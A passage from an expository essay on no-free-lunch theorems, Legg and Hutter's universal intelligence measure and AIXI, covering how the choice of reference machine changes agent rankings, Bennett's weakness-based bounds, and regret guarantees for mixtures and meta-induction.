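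Wolpert points out that equal weights work extremely well in statistical physics, which often gives the same probability to every possible arrangement of a system's parts. In the simplest case, the parts could be a million tiny magnets that each point up or down. Knowing which way some of the magnets point then doesn't help to predict the others, just as in the no free lunch theorem. But the share pointing up will be between 49.85 and 50.15 percent in 99.7 percent of arrangements. So whether an environment is structured enough to learn from also depends on what the agent has to predict.

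### Learning which bias works

Defenders of this view who cite experiments are relying on past success. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that a preference for simplicity helps explain why learning works, but object that past success can't justify the preference. Learning which inductive bias works is itself a learning problem, so their theorem about sequences of problems applies to it.

Suppose a baker has ten ovens, each with three settings that give either good or bad loaves, and every setting on the first nine gives good loaves. There are eight possible combinations of good and bad results for the tenth oven's settings. If all combinations of results across the ten ovens are equally likely, then the simplest rule, that every setting gives good loaves, is no more likely to hold for the tenth oven because it held for the first nine.

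Wolpert illustrates the point with two professors who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. A rule that predicts Smith will keep winning is right in as many possible worlds as the opposite rule, which predicts Jones will start to win, even if Jones has been picking points at random.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends this beyond the conditions of the formal theorems. It argues that any procedure for deciding whether a set of assumptions is adequate rests on assumptions of its own, so the same question arises about the assumptions of any better procedure. It also cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that induction can't determine in which respects the future should resemble the past.

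Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, answer that people can't live without general assumptions about the world, and that these assumptions generally work well. They add that the theorems seem to make general learning futile, which would contradict experience. This answer is circular as a justification of induction, for the reason Hume gave. But the same circularity affects every belief about the future, including the belief that the sun will rise, so it gives no special reason to doubt that learners will keep working.

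A commenter on Byrnes's post replies, without relying on past success, that if all learners tie in a patternless world, the possibility of living in one is no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose a patternless world has 99 percent of the weight and a world where simple rules usually hold has 1 percent. Two learners each answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly in the patternless world, but in the other world one answers 90 percent correctly and the other 60 percent. Their overall averages are 50.4 and 50.1 percent. The better learner stays ahead as long as the world with simple rules has any weight. However, no learner can average more than 50.5 percent, whereas the limit could be as high as 100 percent if the world with simple rules had all the weight.

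The reply works because learners perform equally well in a patternless world. But in the world of card decks, the usual learner does worse than its opposite. If such worlds had enough weight, the ranking of the two learners would reverse.

A learner that had seen many deals could notice that the values even out and start to predict the rarer one. For learners that adapt in this way to keep failing, a world would have to break its patterns at every level, including the pattern of breaking patterns. Another comment on the post calls such worlds "very strange beasts", but their strangeness doesn't prove that they deserve little weight. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore base their own preference for short programs on a theorem rather than on its past success. The theorem limits the preference's regret, which is the extra loss it can suffer compared with another predictor.

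## The view that weighting environments by simplicity gives one scale

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives every computable environment a fixed weight based on its simplicity, so it yields a single scale with one highest score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still uses this idea and describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in Universal AI, the theory built around an ideal agent called AIXI.

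### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its observations and rewards, so games with coin tosses qualify. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them. They add that no law of standard physics is uncomputable in this sense.

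V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit, as does the probability of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a 10-bit program, that probability is 1/1,024. On the kind of reference machine used here, no program is the beginning of another, so a series of tosses can produce at most one program. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and, as Hibbard notes, every score lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the weights by their total to make them add up to exactly 1 would change the scores but not the ranking.

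Suppose there were only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pulling one of two levers, the second rewards it whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the third is chess. A chess computer, a simple learner that tracks the average reward of each action, and a learner that also remembers its last action might score as follows. The complexities and scores are invented.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Learner with memory |
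|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternation | 5 | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| Plain average | | | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The chess computer beats the simple learner if all three environments count equally, but under the simplicity weighting it scores only about a quarter as much as the learner. Legg and Hutter want this result. They compare a similar learner with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but can't exploit even trivial regularities outside chess. In the table, perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to the score. The simple learner would gain about 13 times as much by improving from 0.9 to 1.0 on the lever. The real rules of chess take far more than 10 bits to describe, so their weight would be much smaller.

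### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI starts by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every round, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what just happened. It then considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

For example, suppose that in the game with the twenty $10 notes, the rule that the questioner shoots after a thirteenth Yes adds 10 bits to the program. The harmless game then starts with 1,024 times the weight of the lethal one, and the ratio is the same after twelve rounds because both games produce the same events up to that point. In another lethal game, the questioner shoots after a thirteenth No. Its program is about as long as that of the first lethal game, so the two dangers roughly cancel, and the note on the table is a reason to say Yes.

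AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by construction, so its top score is not evidence that the measure is a good one. A weighted average over environments equals performance in one combined environment, and Leike and Hutter define AIXI as an agent that acts optimally in that combined environment. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

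We still need a proof that some agent reaches the top, because scores could approach a limit that no agent attains. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that rules this out if there are finitely many actions and observations and if later rewards count for less, so that their sum stays finite. AIXI has the best average score, but they also cite Laurent Orseau's proof that it does not eventually become optimal in every computable environment. It explores too little, so it may never try an action that would have turned out better.

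### How close a program can come

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, because no program can compute K. Any program that predicts binary digits earns nothing in a game where each digit is the opposite of its prediction. This game is computable, so it has some weight. No computable environment can oppose AIXI in this way forever, because it would have to compute AIXI's actions. But Hibbard points out that an environment can do so for a limited number of rounds if its program contains a table of AIXI's actions.

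A program can also use a table to imitate AIXI. Leike and Hutter use the fact that two agents score nearly the same if they act alike for long enough. If each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before, all rewards after the 90th round make up less than 1 percent of the total. A program that stored AIXI's response to every history it could face in the first 90 rounds would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. Even with only four possible combinations of observation and reward, the table would need about 5 × 10^53 entries. Such a program exists, although no general procedure could fill in its table. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that for any agent, some computable agent scores as close to it as one likes.

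*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a program can learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity, but must itself be roughly that complex. The reason is again the opposite sequence, which can be generated with the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions. A predictor of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence of little more than 1,000 bits, even with unlimited computing time and data. This failure hardly affects its universal intelligence, though, because an environment of that complexity has a weight of around 2^(−1,000).

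### The reply to the no free lunch objection

Edmonds argues that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the no free lunch theorem does not apply, because they do not weight all environments equally.

That answers Edmonds, but unequal weights don't guarantee that agents will differ. Igel and Toussaint proved that a tie between optimizers requires only that reshuffled versions of the same function have equal weight. Someone still has to show that the simplicity weighting gives some of these versions different weights.

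Legg and Hutter also concede that a more general no free lunch theorem might limit how intelligent agents can be on their scale. The theorem would have to apply only to computable agents, because AIXI has no such limit, and they knew of no theorem like this. They add that if one existed for feasible machines and humans scored above the limit, something in humans would have to be uncomputable.

The later result that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI means that computable agents as a whole have no limit below AIXI's, at least when later rewards count for less. Machines of realistic size and speed could still have a lower limit, since no real computer could hold the table for 90 rounds.

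### The advantage for learners

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask how much learners gain from the simplicity weighting. They weight each list of yes-or-no labels by the probability that the reference machine prints it when running a program chosen by coin tosses.

Lattimore and Hutter's first theorem concerns a learner that has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. If there are enough inputs, some learner has an average error below 50 percent on the rest. The learner in the proof predicts yes if every label so far has been yes. The rule "always yes" keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are, because its program doesn't get longer. The program for a rule with an exception near the end must specify where the exception comes, so that rule's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.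 If the learner has already seen a no, it can do at least as well as chance. If "always yes" has 1 percent of the weight, this guarantees an average error of no more than about 49.5 percent. Lattimore and Hutter call the theorem "extremely weak".

They prove more about a learner that picks the simplest labelling that fits its examples. Suppose there are n inputs, and the learner knows the labels of a random share θ of them. Let K be the complexity of the true labelling for someone who has the inputs. If θ is small, n is large and the inputs are simple to list, then roughly

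error on the other inputs ≤ 2K / (nθ)

With a million inputs, 100,000 known labels and a rule of 1,000 bits, the error is at most about 2 percent, ignoring constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at a few hundred bits. With a rule of 100,000 bits, the bound is 200 percent, so it guarantees nothing. The bound applies to each labelling separately, so it does not require weighting them. It is consistent with the no free lunch theorem because almost all labellings are too complex for the bound to be useful.

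The examples have to be well chosen. Suppose each of the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 is labeled with its first digit. A learner that gets the first eight as examples sees only the label 0, so it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and be wrong every time. If the examples were chosen at random, it would probably find the rule.

The proof relies on the selection of examples being random. Suppose the learner's labelling fits all the examples but differs from the true labelling on many other inputs. The selection must then have missed all of those inputs. Anyone who knew both labellings could then describe the selection briefly, which is impossible if it is random.

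### The advantage for optimizers

Everitt and colleagues prove that optimizers don't all perform equally well under the simplicity weighting if there are enough points to search. Their proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. These functions are reshuffled versions of one another, so equal performance would require them all to have the same weight. But a needle at the first point has a short description, whose length doesn't depend on the number of points. With n points, some needle takes at least log₂ n − 1 bits to describe, which is about 19 bits for a million points. If the needle at the first point takes 10 bits, it has at least about 512 times as much weight as that one.

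The optimizers differ on artificial measures and also on a practical one, the number of evaluations they need to find the maximum. But this proof doesn't show how large the difference is.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a limit on the advantage. For every optimizer, computable or not,

average number of evaluations ≥ c · (n + 1)/2

where c is a positive constant that depends on neither the optimizer nor n. Describing a needle takes at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant, so each of the n needle functions has a weight of at least c/n. Together they keep a share of at least c, however large n becomes. If all positions are equally likely, any optimizer needs (n + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find the needle.

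An optimizer that tries untested points at random needs at most (n + 1)/2 evaluations on average for any function, so no optimizer can be better than random search by more than a factor of 1/c. If c is one millionth, the best optimizer could be up to a million times as fast, but with a trillion points it would still need at least 500,000 evaluations on average. This average must grow at least in proportion to the number of points.

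A second bound holds for computable optimizers and covers many other measures of performance. A short program can simulate an optimizer on every function and output the one it handles worst, so that function is hardly more complex than the optimizer. For an optimizer of 100 bits, the average number of evaluations must be at least around 2^(−100) · n, which has no practical effect unless n, the number of points, exceeds about 10^30. Everitt and colleagues caution against being too pessimistic about these results, because the constants are probably very small.

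The average is also a poor measure of typical performance. Suppose one optimizer needs 10 evaluations on every function without a needle, and another needs 1,000. With a trillion points to search and one millionth of the weight on needle functions, the optimizers' averages are about 500,010 and 501,000. These differ by only 0.2 percent, although the first optimizer is 100 times as fast on the functions that carry nearly all of the weight.

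A learner can handle a needle easily by predicting 0 everywhere, which is wrong at only one point in a trillion. Simplicity therefore helps more with prediction than with search, and agents also have to search. For example, a lock with an unknown combination is a simple environment, but even AIXI would have to try the combinations one by one.

### Whether easy environments should count most

Legg and Hutter argue for the simplicity weighting by pointing out that an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and that many hypotheses fit what it has seen. By Occam's razor, the agent should prefer the simplest of them, and agents that do so should, on average, score higher on a measure of intelligence. The hypotheses are about the environment, so the weights have to depend on the environment's complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there.

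Everitt and colleagues add that if some unknown program generated the problem, it is natural to treat all programs alike and choose one by coin tosses. This produces nearly the same weights as 2^(−K). According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, such a weighting assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which type. But treating the bits of programs equally, rather than functions, is still a choice, and the reference machine determines which programs are short.

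Hibbard's reason for giving complex environments less weight doesn't depend on Occam's razor. Infinitely many environments can have a finite total weight only if the weights approach zero as complexity increases. But the decline could start at any level of complexity, so environments of 1,000 bits could each weigh more than environments of 10 bits.

Hibbard doubts that the simplest environments should count most. Occam's razor favours short programs in Solomonoff induction, where the predictor is looking for a program that explains the data. In a test of intelligence, however, programs are the questions rather than the answers, and longer ones are harder. He also acknowledges that short programs are more likely to occur by chance, and that one may want to weight environments by their probability.

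Which weighting is better depends on the purpose of the score. To estimate how well an agent will do in an unknown environment, each environment should be weighted by its probability, however easy or hard it is. Easy environments do little to distinguish very capable agents, but they don't distort the comparison if every agent gets full marks in them. Occasional slips can distort it, since a person who got bored and sometimes pulled the wrong lever could lose more than they would gain from perfect chess. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

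Each complex environment has little weight, but there are many of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test by generating random programs in a very simple programming language and using them as environments. They discarded programs that ran too long or that lacked an instruction to read input or write output. Almost 40 percent of the rest had ten symbols or fewer, so longer programs carried most of the weight, and an agent could make up for mistakes in a few simple environments by doing better in many complex ones. Programs with fewer than five symbols did not produce very interesting environments, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to the researchers.

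In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random came last, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not lead in shorter runs. The other agents were all general learners of increasing sophistication. None of the agents was a specialist like the chess computer, so the experiment could not test Hibbard's doubt.

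## The objection that the maximum changes with the description language

The weights in universal intelligence depend on the reference machine because program lengths do. Changing the machine alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can change which environments contribute most to the score.

### A machine that favours one environment

Hibbard shows how to build a reference machine that gives a weight of one half to any chosen environment, such as chess. The machine runs chess if its program is the single digit 1. If a program starts with ten 0s, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. All other programs do nothing.

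Chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs at least ten extra bits, so together they weigh at most 1/1,024. On this scale, the chess computer from the earlier table of invented scores gets at least 0.5, and the simple learner, which can't play chess, gets less than 0.001. On the original scale, the learner scored about four times as much as the chess computer. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program of the old one with ten extra bits added.

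The same method can put AIXI behind another agent. Hibbard's environment contains a table of AIXI's actions, and for a limited number of rounds it gives AIXI nothing and a rival the full reward. If most of the reward comes in those rounds, the rival can score higher than AIXI on a scale whose machine gives this environment a large weight. AIXI still ranks first on that scale if it uses the same machine's weights, but here it uses those of a different machine.

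### A threat that AIXI never tests

AIXI also needs a reference machine to set its own initial weights. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI imitate almost any agent, using a construction they call the dogmatic prior.

Suppose an agent repeats one idle action forever. The ordinary machine's weights define a combined environment, ξ. A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as an agent repeats that idle action. Once an agent takes any other action, ν gives zero reward forever. The new machine gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

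As long as AIXI does nothing, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens. Their relative weights therefore never change, and AIXI continues to believe in ν with probability 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent. Let V be the reward it expects from continuing to do nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any other action earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of doing nothing ≥ V

value of any other action ≤ (1/(1 + ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) · 1 < ε

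If V is greater than ε, AIXI does nothing. It never discovers that the threat is empty, because finding out would require an action it has ruled out.

The construction works for every computable agent, not only an idle one. It can make AIXI keep pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.05 a round when the lever beside it gives 1, or copy a predictor that gets only every third binary digit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

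### AIXI at the bottom and idleness at the top

The threat only has to work for a limited time, because late rewards add little to the score. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable agent and any margin, some reference machine makes AIXI score within that margin of the agent's score in every environment.

This agent can perform very badly. An agent that minimizes its expected reward gets the lowest score on the ordinary scale, and a program with a large enough table of that agent's actions can score almost as low. If AIXI's machine leads it to expect zero reward for departing from this program, AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

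On the scale of the machine that penalizes activity, AIXI still has the highest score by definition. But AIXI acts like the idle agent there, so the idle agent scores almost as high. By the same argument, every computable agent scores close to the maximum on some machine's scale.

In a simpler example, which needs no long-lasting threat, the first action determines all later rewards. Pulling the left lever first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and pulling the right lever first leads to 0 forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share the remaining 0.001 among all computable environments in the usual way. An agent that pulls the left lever first scores more than 0.999, and one that pulls the right lever first scores less than 0.001, however well it does in the other environments. Only an agent that chooses its first action at random can score in between. Anyone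 who knows which lever a particular AIXI pulls first can make that lever the one that leads to 0, and AIXI then scores below an agent that always pulls the other lever.

The maximum score can change just as much. If an environment with a weight of 0.999 always gives a reward of 0, no agent can score above 0.001, but if it always gives a reward of 1, every agent scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which all agents tie for the first m rounds. It reads m random binary digits before the rest of the program, and these determine which of the agent's first m actions it reverses. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the actions that reach the environment are equally random whatever the agent chooses. If only these m rounds count, every agent has the maximum score, as in a no free lunch theorem.

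Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, meaning that no other agent dominates it. However, Leike and Hutter's theorem on dominance shows that every agent, including the idle one, is Pareto optimal if all computable environments count, so this property is no reason to rank AIXI highest.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI's initial weights mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. That may be true of the preference for short programs, but this preference doesn't determine which language the programs should be written in.

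### Why prediction recovers from a bad machine

A predictor can start with equally bad weights and lose very little. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.005 to the ordinary mixture of programs and the rest to an absurd hypothesis. It then assigns any sequence at least 0.005 times the probability that the ordinary mixture assigns. If the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the ordinary mixture by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, however long the sequence is. In the example with ε = 0.01, AIXI could lose nearly all of the available reward, even though the ordinary mixture ξ had the same weight of 0.005.

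The difference arises because a predictor observes every digit regardless of its predictions, while an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. A hypothesis that keeps predicting the wrong digits therefore loses its weight. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but not the rewards that other actions would have earned. AIXI also predicts sequences well if it maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

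The guarantee for predictors also has limits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, states the general rule that changing the machine adds no more bits of loss than the length of the translation between the machines. Over a million digits, a 1,000-bit translation adds at most 0.001 bits of loss per digit. But a bad enough machine can make the translation arbitrarily long, and a billion-bit translation would leave no useful guarantee for those million digits.

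### Keeping only what holds on every machine

Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually avoid the problem by proving only theorems that are true for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) extends this practice to a theory's predictions, counting only those that don't change with the machine.

Under this rule, no agent ranks above another. If agent A ranked above agent B on every machine, B couldn't do better than A in any environment, because a machine like Hibbard's could give that environment nearly all the weight and put B first. But when all computable environments count, B does better than A in at least one. Ranking agents therefore requires a narrower choice of machines.

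### The search for a natural machine

An obvious remedy is to exclude contrived machines. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks for a mathematical way to do this. He compares an ordinary machine with one that prints a particular string of a million random digits when its program is the single digit 0. A random program prints this string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and at least one half on the contrived one.

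Müller noticed that the contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra digit, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-digit string to imitate the contrived one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. He therefore considered a random walk among universal machines, in which each random digit fed to a machine can make it behave like another machine from then on. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would measure how natural the machines are.

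No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th machine leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The probability of following the chain forever is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.289

The walk therefore has a substantial chance of never returning to where it started, and the shares never settle.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but none of these sets is uniquely natural, because relabelling the outputs of all machines in such a set gives another that works equally well. Müller illustrates this with a gas. Its possible states can be encoded as binary strings in many ways, and which states have short descriptions depends partly on the code. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

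That conclusion means mathematics alone can't single out a machine. People can still have other grounds for preferring the ordinary machine to the contrived one. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) looks for an objective choice in physics, though it leaves much of the connection between physics and program length to future work. If the physics of the actual world determines the machine, it also determines the weights, so the maximum still depends on the environment.

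Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young proves that a weighted mixture of the predictions of all universal machines is equivalent to the predictions of a single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

### Short translations and symmetric weights

Leike and Hutter also consider accepting only machines with short translations to and from an ordinary one. The table gives their upper limits on translation length for the two bad machines, omitting a constant that depends on the ordinary machine. K is again the length of the shortest description.

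| Bad machine | Bits to run it on the ordinary machine | Bits to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents tie for m rounds | K(m) | m |
| Threat for departing from agent π | K(π) + K(ε) | about log₂(1/ε) |

The requirement excludes the first machine if m is large. The second is harder to exclude, because the idle agent has a very short description and log₂(1/ε) is only 7 or 8 bits for ε = 0.01. Leike and Hutter themselves object that someone still has to choose the ordinary machine.

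A ranking stays the same under a change of language if the translations between the two languages are short enough. If the translations in both directions take at most one bit, no environment's weight changes by more than a factor of 2, so the ratio of two agents' scores changes by at most a factor of 4. In the earlier table of invented scores, the learner with memory scored about 4.4 times as much as the chess computer, so it would still rank higher. With two bits in each direction, the ratio could change by a factor of 16 and the order could reverse. Translations between real programming languages usually take far more than two bits.

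Another possible restriction is symmetry. Leike and Hutter mention that an agent that acts at random can score exactly 1/2 under symmetric weights. One way to make the weights symmetric is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. The idle agent then also scores 1/2, because it behaves the same way in both.

But symmetry doesn't determine the ranking of agents that respond to rewards. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 in the first round, and in the second round the left lever leads to 1 forever and the right lever to 0 forever. Its mirror image gives 0 in the first round, and in the second round the right lever leads to 1 forever and the left lever to 0 forever. If these two environments have nearly all the weight and the first reward counts for little, an agent that goes left after a 1 and right after a 0 scores almost 1,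 while an agent with the opposite rule scores almost 0. Giving most of the weight to a different symmetric pair would reverse their order.

### More exploration

AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, so one could add exploration. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which sometimes explores even when exploring seems worse according to its current beliefs. In every computable environment and with every reference machine, the average gap between BayesExp's expected future reward and the best it could still achieve approaches zero. AIXI doesn't have this property.

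To meet this guarantee, BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still achievable, so an agent that walks into an inescapable trap where every action earns zero still meets it. The property doesn't provide a scale either, because an agent either has it or doesn't, no matter how long it takes to learn.

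Traps are the main obstacle here. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the agent can observe its current state and can always return to any other state. If the agent looks further ahead as time passes, its expected reward approaches the best possible, whatever its initial weights were and without added exploration. A threat of zero reward forever can't occur in such environments. Real agents can break things they can't repair, so this class leaves out much of what makes action difficult.

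### Bennett's upper bounds

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the difficulty comes from treating an agent as software that acts on the world through an interpreter, because what the software does then depends on the interpreter. He calls this view computational dualism. He proposes to describe the agent and its surroundings as a single system, with cognition as part of the environment, and claims that this makes objective upper bounds on intelligence possible.

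*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) starts its definitions from a set of mutually exclusive states of the environment. A body can make finitely many distinctions between these states, and those distinctions form its vocabulary. A policy is a set of distinctions that can all hold together, and it constrains what the system does. The policy's weakness, which Bennett now calls freedom, is the number of ways to add more distinctions without contradiction, including adding none. Among the policies that fit the observed task, his ideal learner chooses the weakest, not the one with the shortest description. This learner sets the upper bound, which Bennett doesn't expect any practical system to reach.

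Suppose a cook can serve soup, salad or bread at lunch and dinner, and two policies fit everything observed so far. The first permits soup and salad at both meals. The second permits all three dishes at lunch but only soup at dinner. If a policy permits n dishes at a meal, there are 2^n − 1 ways to narrow the choice while keeping at least one dish. Multiplying the counts for the two meals gives the first policy a weakness of 3 × 3 = 9 and the second 7 × 1 = 7, so the ideal learner chooses the first.

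If the vocabulary is changed to distinguish white bread from brown, the first policy still has a weakness of 9. The second now permits four dishes at lunch, so its weakness rises to 15 × 1 = 15 and the ideal learner chooses it instead. Bennett acknowledges that changing the language changes the measure, so a comparison "requires one fixed embodied language and rule".

Bennett's vocabulary is less arbitrary than a reference machine, because it consists of the distinctions that a particular body can make. For one body in one environment, which policy is weakest can be a matter of fact. But two agents with different bodies may have different vocabularies, and comparing them requires a common one. Even if a bound for a particular body and environment is objective, it isn't a maximum independent of the environment.

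The argument for the weakest policy also depends on weights. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) treats all tasks in the vocabulary as equally likely. This doesn't conflict with the no free lunch theorems, because they concern learners that give one answer to each question, while Bennett's policies can permit several. Suppose a future task is equally likely to require any nonempty subset of three dishes. A policy that permits only one dish meets one of the seven possible requirements, a policy that permits two meets three, and a policy that permits all three meets all seven. The weaker policy does better because it permits more dishes, and it doesn't need to predict which ones the task will require.

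Bennett reports that his 2025 doctoral thesis "repaired and restated" the original proof. He also reports that, in earlier experiments, choosing the weakest policy beat choosing the shortest description by 110 to 500 percent.

In his 2026 experiments, he trained neural networks on data in which some of twelve outputs were much more common than others, and tested them on data in which all twelve were equally common. Choosing among the trained networks with a rule based on weakness, instead of by accuracy on data like the training data, raised the share of test items they matched within eight attempts from 31.7 to 38.9 percent. The rule did better in 29 of 30 trials. However, the test favoured networks with varied outputs by design, and the rule could use unlabelled test inputs that the accuracy-based method didn't. When both methods had to choose among networks with the same training settings,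 the average gain fell to about 0.6 percentage points.

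## Whether a best predictor can be defined without weighting environments

A predictor's average score depends on how environments are weighted. Comparing it with rival predictors on whatever data arrive requires no weighting. If it never does much worse than any of them, it has a claim to be the best.

### The regret of a mixture

Suppose a predictor gives probabilities for the next binary digit and loses log₂(1/q) bits when it gave probability q to the digit that occurred. The probability ν(x) that a predictor ν gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each digit in turn, so its total loss on x is log₂(1/ν(x)).

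Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … with positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most 1. Their mixture ξ gives each sequence the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x)

No term of this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term wᵢ · νᵢ(x). This limits the mixture's regret, which is its extra loss compared with a rival:

regret of ξ against νᵢ = log₂(νᵢ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

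The bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the mixture. A predictor with a weight of 2^(−100) can outperform the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the data. Over a million digits, that is at most 0.0001 bits per digit.

For example, suppose one forecaster always gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.9, another always gives it 0.1, and each has a weight of 1/2. If ten 1s arrive, the first forecaster loses 1.52 bits and the mixture loses 2.52. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first two digits. The mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 0.5. The first forecaster's weight then rises to 0.9, so the mixture gives the second 1 a probability of 0.82.

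The bound also limits the number of mistakes. If the mixture always predicts the digit to which it assigns the higher probability, it makes a mistake only when it assigned the actual digit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. So if a predictor with a weight of 2^(−100) in the mixture predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, the mixture makes at most 100 mistakes.

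This guarantee only limits the gap between the mixture and its members, so if all the members predict badly, the mixture may too. It is also useless for short sequences. A predictor that always answers one half loses only 50 bits on 50 digits, so a 100-bit limit on the gap doesn't ensure that the mixture does any better.

Weights are still needed, but they now apply to predictors, and an infinite list of predictors can't have equal weights any more than an infinite list of environments can. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes a formal correspondence between predictors and probabilistic environments, since both assign a probability to every sequence. A weighting of predictors is therefore also a weighting of environments. But the guarantee now holds on each sequence separately and not just on average, and the weights only determine the margin by which it allows each rival to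 do better.

### Meta-induction and the no free lunch theorem

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to answer Hume. In *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, he accepts that the no free lunch theorem can be regarded as a mathematical proof of Hume's scepticism if all environments are weighted equally. He responds with meta-induction, a method that combines the predictions of other methods according to their past success. In the long run it does about as well as the best method it has access to, and the proof of this doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. If inductive methods have the best record so far, meta-induction relies mostly on them. Someone who can't show that induction will work would still have a reason to use it, because no accessible alternative can do much better in the long run.

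Wolpert replies that the no free lunch theorems still apply, because meta-induction is itself a rule for predicting from data. It is right half the time when averaged over all binary sequences, as is every other rule.

The oatmeal example shows that both claims are true. Each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N), so three days have eight possible histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that every learner makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. The table compares two learners. One always predicts a tasty bowl. The other copies whichever of two rules, "always tasty" and "never tasty", has been right more often, and predicts a tasty bowl when they are tied.

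| Bowls | Errors of the better rule | Always "tasty" | Copies the leading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Both learners make 12 errors in total, so their average regret against the better rule is also the same. But the first learner's largest regret is three errors, and the second's is two. No learner that has to answer yes or no can have a largest regret below two, because every such learner is wrong about all three bowls in some history, and the better rule makes at most one error in any history.

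Wolpert classes this as a head-to-head difference, like the one between Anna and Ben, and says that conventional decision theory gives no reason to care about it. That is right for someone who has weights for the environments and wants the best average, but it is less convincing for someone without weights, because limiting the largest regret is then one of the few goals left.

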